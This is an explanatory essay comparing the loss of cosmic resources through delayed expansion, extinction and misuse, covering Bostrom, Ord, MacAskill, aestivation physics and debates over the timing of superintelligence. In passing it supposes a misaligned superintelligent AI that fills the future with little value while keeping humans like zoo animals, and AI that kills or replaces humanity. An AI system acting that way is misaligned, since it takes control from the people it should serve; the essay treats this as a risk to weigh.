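# Misusing cosmic resources compared with delayed expansion and extinction

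## Three ways to lose the value of cosmic resources

Cosmic resources, or the cosmic endowment, are the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Nearly all of them lie beyond the solar system and are currently unused. They interest moral philosophers because of their size. If worthwhile lives, or anything else of value, can exist around other stars, most of the value that people and their descendants could ever create depends on what happens there. A civilization could lose that value by expanding late, dying out, or surviving but misusing the resources it reaches. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed delay against extinction in 2003 and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Since 2025, William MacAskill, Fin Moorhouse and others have argued that misuse could lose more value than extinction, because a society can be rich, peaceful and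 permanent and still achieve very little of what it could have.

A civilization that can build ships able to travel between galaxies could lose the value of cosmic resources in three ways. It could stay home for a million years, then set out and make excellent use of every galaxy it can still reach. It could be wiped out by a war the year before launch. Or it could launch on time and settle everything within reach, but fill it with things of almost no value, perhaps machines that feel nothing or monuments to a founder. For the first million years, an outside observer could not tell the delayed civilization from the extinct one, since both leave other galaxies untouched, and would probably mistake the wasteful civilization for the successful one. Yet the delayed civilization eventually achieves nearly all the value it could have, while the wasteful one may achieve hardly more than the extinct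 one.

### What there is to reach

The expansion of the universe limits what any civilization could reach, however good its engineering. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) defines the "affectable universe" as the region that anything leaving Earth now could reach at up to the speed of light. This sphere around Earth has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. Ord calculates that it contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is so uncertain, and between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars.

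Why should there be an edge at all, given unlimited time? Gravity holds our own small group of about 55 galaxies together, but the space between that group and all the others is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. Cosmologists handle this with a map on which distant galaxies stay roughly in place and distances are those of today. A light ray leaving now covers one light year of the map in its first year. Once space has stretched to twice its present scale, the same ray covers only half a light year of the map per year. Write *a*(*t*) for the scale of space relative to today, and the total distance the ray will ever cover is

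$$r = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}.$$

In the standard model of cosmology, the scale factor *a*(*t*) eventually doubles every 12 billion years. The light ray then travels half as far across the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, so the total distance it can cover is finite. If space doubled at that rate from today onward, the limit would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. The actual limit is 16.5 billion light years because space is currently expanding at a somewhat faster proportional rate. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies in today's observable universe lie within that radius, and the rest are permanently out of reach.

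These figures are upper limits, and a real civilization might fall far short of them. The distance ships can reach is proportional to their speed, and the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of that distance, so ships that average a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, or roughly 20 million galaxies. About 98% of the matter in the region is dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. This uncertainty matters less when comparing losses, because the comparison depends mostly on the share of the reachable total that each loss removes.

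A more basic doubt is whether dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the acceleration, has a constant density, as Ord's figures assume. That assumption looks less secure now than in 2021. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the distances of galaxies, has produced data that favour a changing density. According to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), no single dataset accounts for the signal, though its strength varies with the choice of data and analysis. One of the models in *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) gives a 93.8% probability, under its starting assumptions, that the universe will eventually stop expanding and contract. However, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a lumpy universe whose dark energy is constant on average.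 One of the 20 inferred values consistent with DESI's, so lumpiness is a possible explanation for the signal, but the result is too rare to explain it away.

The amount of cosmic resources within reach depends on whether the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If it does, only a finite number of galaxies are reachable, much as Ord describes, even if dark energy changes modestly. If the acceleration stops, the limit of 16.5 billion light years no longer applies and would have to be recalculated. The figure of 20 billion galaxies therefore depends on the standard cosmological model, and is probably the best estimate available, but it is not settled.

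### A scale on which to compare the losses

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, offers a scale for the value of futures. A count of galaxies can't measure this value because it leaves out what anyone does with them. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, scores 0. A best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. Reaching it takes extraordinary good fortune, but it need not be the best future that physics permits. A near-best future scores at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future scores more than 0.5.

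A score of 0.3 looks like a measurement, but nobody has measured anything. The numbers record which gambles would be worth taking. Suppose that having some future for certain is exactly as good as a lottery with probability *p* of a best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. Then the value of that future is

$$v = p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times 0 = p.$$

So a future is worth less than 0.5 if having it for certain would be worse than a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction. For example, a happy society might last a billion years and never leave the solar system. Someone who would refuse to trade that future for the coin flip must score it at 0.5 or above, and someone who would trade only when the chance of the best future exceeds 90% must score it at 0.9.

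The same method also defines values below zero. A future has value −1 if a coin flip between it and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. A future filled with suffering could have a far lower value.

This definition makes "most futures are worth less than half" a much stronger claim than it sounds. If it is true, then for many futures that would be wonderful to live in, one ought to hope instead for a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Forethought concedes that this is unintuitive, which matters because a mediocre future, one that achieves only a small share of what was feasible, may contain no misery and give its inhabitants nothing to complain about. The 0.5 line is not special, since by construction moving from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as moving from 0.45 to 0.55.

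The scale works only for moral views whose rankings obey the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the standard conditions for representing preferences as expected value. Such a view must rank any two prospects, so the scale doesn't apply to a view on which a small contented society and a galactic civilization are incomparable. The rankings must also not be circular. For any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, there must be some odds at which a gamble on those two is exactly as good as that outcome. Finally, mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it.

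People who accept the axioms can still disagree greatly about a future's score, because the score depends on the moral view used as well as on the future itself. In one of Forethought's illustrations, common-sense utopia, a free and happy society of a hundred billion people, scores 0.0001 on a view with no upper limit on value and 0.8 on views with a limit.

Assume for now that value is proportional to resources. On Ord's figures, a civilization that waits a million years and then does everything right loses about 0.02% of the galaxies, so it scores about 0.9998 on the scale. One that dies out scores 0 by stipulation. One that misuses its galaxies could score anywhere from just under 1 to well below 0, depending on what it does with them. This range accounts for much of the difficulty of the comparison. We can compute the loss from a delay of known length, but any estimate of the loss from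 bad use depends on how likely we think each outcome is.

### Where misuse falls among existential catastrophes

Much of the literature instead sorts futures by whether an existential catastrophe has happened. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". The second half of the definition is easy to forget, but it matters because it includes some futures in which intelligent life survives.

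Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four classes. It defines them in relation to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilization collapses and does not recover.
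- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later destroys them for good.

Flawed realization includes cases where a civilization has mature technology but uses it so poorly that it achieves only a small fraction of the possible value. One of Bostrom's examples is a world where non-conscious machine intelligence has replaced biological intelligence, which is almost exactly the wasteful civilization in the story above. The late starters are not on the list, although a delay that never ended would count as permanent stagnation.

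Comparing extinction with misuse is different from comparing existential risk with everything else. The first comparison separates futures in which everyone dies from futures in which people survive and waste what they have. The second groups extinction with severe, permanent misuse and separates both from milder shortfalls. MacAskill and his co-author point out in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if the species survived. So would a misaligned superintelligent AI that created a nearly worthless future while conserving *Homo sapiens* much as people conserve giant pandas. Conversely, the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if equally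 intelligent and sentient successors take over.

How bad must misuse be before it counts? Writers draw the line in different places, and the differences are large enough to change who appears to disagree with whom. Greaves favours a definition by expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction α of what immediate extinction, *X*, would remove:

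$$E[V] - E_C[V] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V] - E_X[V]\bigr).$$

Here *E*[*V*] is the expected value of the future before the event, and the subscripts mark what it would be if *C* or *X* happened. The threshold is deliberately vague. Greaves suggests that α might be 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable.

She measures losses against the expected value of the future, which may be far less than the achievable value. Suppose the expected value is 0.1, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the achievable value is 1. If α is 90%, an event is an existential catastrophe only if it pushes the expected value below 0.01. An event that fixed the future at 0.1 would not count, because it would remove no expected value, even though nine tenths of the achievable value would be permanently lost. This matters if a mediocre future is the likely default, because under this definition the default can never be a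 catastrophe.

MacAskill counts even fewer outcomes as failing to survive. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as a near-total loss of value within this century. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026) specifies that a loss is near-total only if the future's value lies within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A civilization that permanently achieves 1% of what it could have achieved has therefore survived by MacAskill's definition, though it has suffered an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's. The table applies both definitions to four imaginary outcomes, with values chosen only for illustration.

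| Permanent outcome | Value | Kind of loss | Existential catastrophe for Bostrom? | Survival for MacAskill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies before expansion | 0 | Extinction | Yes | No |
| Unconscious machines fill the galaxies | 0.0005 | Misuse | Yes | No |
| A pleasant society leaves nearly everything idle | 0.01 | Misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Most resources go to good but not excellent uses | 0.6 | Milder shortfall | No | Yes |

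Much of the apparent disagreement between MacAskill and Bostrom concerns the pleasant society in the third row. MacAskill says that improving the futures in which we survive could matter more than survival, but part of the improvement he has in mind is preventing outcomes that Bostrom had already classified as existential catastrophes. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, which already includes preventing severe misuse. The two actually disagree about the fourth row and every other outcome that is too good to be a catastrophe but well short of the best.

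### Two meanings of "astronomical waste"

The term "astronomical waste" is also ambiguous. Bostrom introduced it for the cost of delay, in a paper subtitled *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*. Stars burn without anyone using their energy, and every year before expansion adds to the lives that are never lived. Many later writers use the term differently. The topic page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, collects examples. Carl Shulman writes of the expected astronomical waste if an asteroid made humanity extinct, and Siebe Rozendal calls extinction itself an astronomical waste. In both cases, the loss comes from expansion never happening rather than from its delay.

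The shift is understandable, since Bostrom concluded that the risk of never expanding outweighs the loss from expanding late, and readers attached his memorable title to the part of the argument that mattered most. But a reader who first meets "astronomical waste" as a reason to prevent extinction, and then finds it defined as the loss from delay, may conclude that Bostrom was calling for haste, when he was arguing for the opposite. The EA Forum page suggests "astronomical stakes" for what a failed or flawed expansion would lose, which would leave "astronomical waste" with its original meaning. "Delay cost" is a plainer term for that meaning, and readers are unlikely to confuse it with extinction.

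## What a year of delay costs

Bostrom quantified the loss from delay by estimating how many people the unused stars could support. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes the Milky Way. It is a small part of what a civilization could reach, but it is large enough for his purpose, and another civilization is more likely to reach more distant regions first.

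He takes the supercluster to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Around each he imagines a planet-sized computer running on the star's energy, which by one engineering estimate could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of a mind's surroundings to give it ordinary experiences would, he thinks, add little. Dividing gives

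$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

minds running at any moment. If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay forgoes 10<sup>38</sup> lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so each second forgoes about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives, which he rounds to 10<sup>29</sup>.

For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, Bostrom gives a lower bound. If an average star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> of them, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives. He also mentions a much higher estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, 10<sup>46</sup> lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilization could use all the order that the supercluster loses, which no known technology comes close to doing.

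All these figures are based on the assumption that a year's delay loses a year's worth of lives. That is true for a resource like sunlight, which is lost if nobody captures it, but not for a resource that lasts until it is used, because a late start then moves the same lives to later dates.

### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Because settlement might never happen, the loss of 10<sup>29</sup> lives for each second of delay does not justify haste. Taken alone, that figure would seem an overwhelming argument for it, since bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could. Bostrom makes this point before arguing for the opposite policy.

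Suppose that expansion eventually happens with probability *P*, that the resources are usable for *T* years from now, and that each year of use is worth *R*. With no delay, the expected value is *PRT*. Waiting *d* years while raising the probability by Δ*P* changes it to (*P* + Δ*P*)*R*(*T* − *d*). For small changes, the wait pays off if

$$d < \frac{\Delta P}{P}\,T.$$

The value of a year, *R*, cancels out, so this choice is the same whether a second is worth 10<sup>29</sup> lives or 10<sup>13</sup>.

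Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't state the horizon he used, but if *P* is close to 1, *T* must be about a billion years, since 1% of a billion is 10 million. He describes the lifespan of galaxies as billions of years, so a billion is the low end, which is presumably why he wrote "over". If *T* were 5 billion, a percentage point would be worth 50 million years. Pessimists should accept even longer delays. If the chance of expansion is only one half, each percentage point is worth twice as many years, because delay makes no difference if expansion never happens.

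Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. On the billion-year horizon, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

The argument depends on value adding up across people and not shrinking merely because it comes later, though Bostrom allows both conditions to be relaxed somewhat and gives speed more weight on person-affecting views. It shows how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worth accepting, but not whether slowing a particular technology would reduce the risk at all. A delay that only left people exposed to the same danger for longer would waste time and make them less safe.

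### Galaxies slipping out of reach

Ord works out the delay cost from geometry. The affectable universe's radius of 16.5 billion light years currently shrinks by about one light year per year. Because volume goes as the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx 3\times\frac{1}{16.5\times 10^{9}} = \frac{1}{5.5\times 10^{9}} \text{ per year}.$$

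Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. Out of roughly 17.5 billion galaxies, that is about 3 galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. His estimates for longer delays follow.

| Delay before departure | Loss, as a share of the galaxies reachable today |
|---|---|
| A million years | 0.02% |
| Ten million years | 0.2% |
| A hundred million years | 2% |
| A billion years | 20% |
| Ten billion years | 80% |
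| 150 billion years | 99.9999997% |

For the first billion years, the loss is nearly proportional to the wait. The loss then slows because the radius of the reachable region shrinks more slowly as space stretches. By 150 billion years, only our own group of galaxies remains within reach. Ord finds very similar percentages for ships at any steady speed above 2% of the speed of light.

At one part in 5 billion a year, losing 1% of the volume takes about 50 million years, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 50 million years of delay. This is five times Bostrom's figure because the two figures measure different losses. Bostrom counts the lost time for using the galaxies, and assumes that at least a billion years would be available. Ord counts the galaxies that drop out of reach, which at the present rate would all be lost in 5 billion years. A late civilization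 might suffer both losses. If exactly a billion years were available, each year of delay would then lose 1.2 billionths of the total, and one percentage point of survival would still be worth about 8 million years of delay.

Each year of delay loses three galaxies, which sounds like an emergency, but Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. He is right about choices in which everything at stake scales with the size of the universe. If there were twice as many galaxies, delay and extinction would both lose twice as much, so the comparison would stay the same. His argument doesn't work when the alternative is a fixed good, such as curing a disease a year sooner. If value is proportional to resources, the absolute number then matters, and losing three galaxies would be worse than any disease.

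Waiting can pay off even for a civilization that faces no risk. Stuart Armstrong, in *To reduce astronomical waste*, assumes that people have already solved every safety problem and still advises them to take their time, because slightly faster probes beat an earlier start. Anders Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives the condition. A ship that leaves *d* years later but travels at speed *v*<sub>2</sub> instead of *v*<sub>1</sub> arrives first at distance *L* if

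$$L\left(\frac{1}{v_1}-\frac{1}{v_2}\right) > d.$$

A journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light takes about a billion years, so travelling faster by about one part in a billion makes up for leaving a year later.

Real improvements in engines could be far larger than that. Braking is the hard part of the journey, because a probe has to carry the fuel it needs to stop. Armstrong estimates that fission rockets could stop a probe travelling at about 50% of the speed of light, and fusion rockets one travelling at 80%. If the probes could keep up those speeds, the faster ones would reach about four times as many galaxies, because the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the speed. A civilization could take a billion years to develop fusion rockets, lose 20% of the galaxies in the meantime, and still reach more than three times as many as if it had left at once with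 fission rockets.

### Fuel burned unused

The expansion of the universe carries whole galaxies out of reach. Meanwhile, stars in the galaxies still within reach are burning, and their light escapes into empty space. How much is lost this way depends on what a future civilization could use as fuel.

If starlight is the only usable fuel, the loss from a year of delay is of the same order as the loss from cosmic expansion. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year its light goes unused wastes about one part in 10 billion of its lifetime output. Heavy stars burn out much sooner, while the smallest red dwarfs last for trillions of years.

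But nearly all of a star's energy is in its mass. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) calculates that a typical star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its life. Ord points out that matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light on the way in, over 80 times as much. A civilization that could use this energy would lose little from the starlight that had already escaped. Spread over 10 billion years, 0.07% is about one part in 15 trillion a year, some 3,000 times less than the loss from cosmic expansion. Nobody knows how to build such a power plant or an intergalactic ship, but a civilization that can cross between galaxies would have plenty of time to work on the power plant.

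Paul Christiano reaches a similar answer with a much cruder argument that uses almost no physics. In a 2013 essay, also called *Astronomical waste*, he starts from the age of the universe, which is at least 10 billion years. If natural processes had been destroying one part in a million of usable resources each year since then, practically nothing would be left. So before looking at any details, we shouldn't expect them to destroy much more than one part in 10 billion a year. Ord's calculated rate is about twice that, which is good agreement for an order-of-magnitude argument. The argument could miss a process that began recently. It also doesn't limit what people might do to the resources or to one another's access to them.

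Unlike the estimate of three galaxies a year, Christiano's bound doesn't depend on how dark energy behaves, which the DESI data have made less certain. If the expansion of space continued but stopped accelerating, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach and the yearly loss from expansion would fall to zero, although Ord warns that most distant matter might decay before anyone arrived. If dark energy instead grew denser over time, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilization would have only a limited time to use anything. Sandberg and colleagues think this "Big Rip" is probably far in the future, in which case a civilization would still lose very little by delaying a few years.

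### Settling early and using resources late

So far, delay has meant both claiming and using resources later, but a civilization could delay only their use. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it should claim resources early and use them extremely late. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. They suggest that we may see no aliens because aliens settled their region of space long ago and are waiting for it to cool.

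The case for waiting comes from the physics of computation. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Careful design can avoid most erasures, but computers make errors, and correcting an error means erasing something. A given store of energy therefore pays for more computation in colder surroundings. The natural place to dump the heat is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang. It is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as space stretches. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of around 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, which comes from faint radiation that accelerating expansion itself produces. Each joule could then pay for about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computation as it can today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth alone, turned into energy at that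 date, would power more computation than the entire observable universe would if someone burned it now.

Sandberg and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve the full gain. Near the minimum temperature, a machine the size of a supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to shed the heat from a single erasure. They consider 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects cause most of the errors and further cooling stops helping. The background radiation will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain would still be more than a hundred million-fold.

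They add that such enormous stakes strengthen the case for reducing risk first. Strictly, though, multiplying the value of every successful future by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between the losses from delay and from extinction. Aestivation does strengthen the case in another way, by removing part of the loss from delay. A civilization that plans to wait hundreds of billions of years before using a galaxy loses nothing by starting a million years late, except the galaxies that recede before it can claim them.

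How much those galaxies matter depends on what is valuable. If value adds up from place to place, losing a galaxy also means losing its multiplied potential, and the proportional loss is still one part in 5 billion a year. If value instead lies in one connected project, such as a single vast computation, distant galaxies could contribute only while they were still in contact, when the universe would be fairly warm. Ord estimates that even a billion of them might do only about as much as one galaxy could do alone in 500 billion years' time. For a project like that, there is little reason to hurry beyond the nearest large cluster.

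Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physics behind the gain. They argue that the resource erasure really consumes is order, meaning the gap between a system's present entropy *S*, a measure of its disorder, and the greatest entropy it could have, *S*<sub>max</sub>. The number of bits that a civilization can erase by using up this gap is

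$$N = \frac{S_{\max}-S}{k\ln 2},$$

and the temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in it. Take one hot body and one cold one. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can clear a computer's memory and push the disorder into the cold body, until both bodies reach the same temperature. Today's universe is full of such differences, so a civilization could use them now and lose nothing by it. In Bennett and colleagues' reading, the case for aestivation assumes that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, when there are plenty of other places to put it.

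Waiting would start to pay only once a civilization controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every difference within it. The one remaining difference would then be between that matter, at temperature *T*<sub>R</sub>, and the cooling background, at temperature *T*. In a simple model, Bennett and colleagues find that the number of bits it could still erase is proportional to

$$\frac{T_R}{T}-1-\ln\frac{T_R}{T}.$$

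This comes to 0.31 when the matter is twice as warm as the background, and 992 when it is a thousand times as warm. A civilization that used up the temperature difference at the earlier point would get less than a three-thousandth of what it could have had by waiting.

The reply is convincing about the present universe. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that an ordered store of something other than energy could be used to erase information, but they assumed that making one would take work unless it already existed in nature. Bennett and colleagues point out that such stores are abundant in nature. They are less sure about the far future, because their model treats the background as an inexhaustible heat sink, and they accept that a more realistic model could undermine both sides' conclusions.

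The dispute over aestivation has little effect on how much a civilization loses by departing late. If aestivation works, secured resources become more useful with time. If it doesn't, they can still last as long as someone protects them from running down. Bennett and colleagues see the cooling of the universe as an extra reason to control as much matter as possible, including inert matter that would otherwise be useless. A civilization could use it to build containers that trap background radiation, dump disorder there, and still be able to reverse the process later. Both groups would have a civilization claim the galaxies early, but they disagree about when it should start using them.

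## When delay costs more than the cosmic rate

At Ord's yearly rate, setting out ten years late would lose about two billionths of the reachable galaxies, if nothing else went wrong. But at today's death rate, more than 600 million people would die in that time. A war or an engineered disease might also end civilization before expansion began, rivals might claim the galaxies first, or the delay might become permanent. Any of these could make a year of delay far worse than the loss of galaxies alone would, though how much they matter depends partly on whose lives count.

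### People who die while waiting

Bostrom's case for patience depends on counting people who might never exist, as he acknowledged in 2003. A person-affecting view counts what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, and gives no weight to creating additional happy people. On this view, the 10<sup>29</sup> lives forgone each second don't matter, because nobody misses out on them. Extinction still matters, but much less. If nobody now alive will survive to use the stars, extinction would take about 40 years from each living person. Bostrom puts that loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction one important cause among several.

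He thinks living people may have more at stake than that. Medicine might learn to stop ageing within their lifetimes, and he considers it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. A person who then lived for billions of years with a greatly expanded mind might gain so much that even a small chance of it would outweigh everything else, as long as extra years don't lose their value. But people alive today will benefit only if civilization survives and they live until the technology arrives. Someone who counts only existing people therefore can't always put safety first, and must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before the technology arrives.

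Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might kill everyone or might cure ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die of the disease without it, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The disease stands for ordinary mortality, which is about 170,000 deaths a day.

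His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 97.1\%.$$

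Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

The second model allows for waiting. People die at a yearly rate *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after it, while safety research reduces the risk of a fatal launch from its starting level *p*<sub>0</sub> at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy is

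$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years. In both cases the launch comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%, because from then on more people would die waiting than another year of research would save. Very slow research favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast research does so because a short wait is enough.

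Bostrom then adds refinements, some of which favour waiting and others an earlier launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people discount future years at 3%, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Adding a moderate reluctance to gamble with one's life raises the best wait to about four years. Giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

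Safety research may also speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In most of Bostrom's scenarios where this happens, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years between building the system and deploying it widely. If people can also choose how quickly to build it, they should often hurry. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the length of the pause should depend on the results of safety tests, and that a cure for ageing found by other means would justify a much longer wait.

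The model simplifies by assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. That rate fits an average of 40 remaining years, but it is too high for the next decade because most people are not yet old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the model's rate. If the rate rises to 0.9% as today's population ages, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of nearly ten years, instead of eight months, when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. So even people who care only about those now alive may have reason to be much more patient than his basic figures suggest.

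In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves the impersonal case, in which all possible future lives count, for later work, so he doesn't withdraw his 2003 conclusion.

### What the critics object to

One of the main complaints is that Bostrom leaves that case for later. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström accuses him of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that a particular moral view would imply this. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for which analysis he publishes first, since an AI catastrophe might come before the second appears. He also objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

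Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom replies that love for one's children favours waiting but love for one's parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he postponed. On consent, he holds that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, just as it helps a patient.

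Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this exchange took place, rejects the moral view itself. He argues that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality and might well have driven humanity extinct. Bostrom answers that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible ethics. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about their living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever exist. Habryka accepts this, but says that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

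Another commenter reran the second model to see how much a little concern for future people would change the result. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations could wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000. This is the longest wait that person would accept, not necessarily the best one. But life expectancy falls slowly at first as the wait grows, so even a modest concern for future generations could justify years of extra caution.

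A further objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model would then treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. The commenter argues that most of us would find it monstrous to accept the certain deaths, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replies that his simplest model was meant only to show when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also sees a possible moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to advance. Even if that difference exists, the surviving 3% could still settle the galaxies, and the model gives this no value.

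### A year for ten points, or a decade for one

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026), who wants AI to develop faster, says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because faster medical progress might have saved nearly a billion people who would die during the delay.

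Both verdicts follow from counting the people now alive. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay and about 620 million during a ten-year delay, somewhat fewer than Barnett says. Waiting one year to cut the risk by ten points would save 800 million expected lives and lose 62 million, while waiting ten years to cut it by one point would save 80 million and lose 620 million. The break-even point is about 16 months of delay per percentage point. This assumes that AI would save everyone who would otherwise die during the delay. If it saved only half of them, each point would justify waiting twice as long.

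Bostrom's 2003 argument held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Barnett rejects that figure for AI because he expects AI systems that replaced humanity to settle space themselves. This objection is about how much value would be lost through extinction rather than through delay. He also doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years, or that a pause would reduce the risk much. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found. As the commenter titotal objects, this is an odd argument for going faster, since people find it harder to adapt to rapid change. The argument also applies only to faults that people survive and can then fix.

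### Dangers that build up year by year

Delay can be expensive even for someone who counts every future life, because a civilization that waits might be destroyed while it waits. Suppose that it faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanent catastrophe each year until it expands, and that expansion then ends the danger. Each year of waiting loses one part in 10,000 of the expected value of the future. Cosmic expansion takes about one part in 5 billion, so the danger makes a year of delay about 500,000 times as costly:

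$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{1/5{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 500{,}000.$$

Even a yearly extinction risk of one in a million would make a year of delay 5,000 times as harmful as the cosmic rate alone implies. If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and survival is otherwise nearly certain, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies about a century of delay, instead of the 50 million years the cosmic rate alone would allow.

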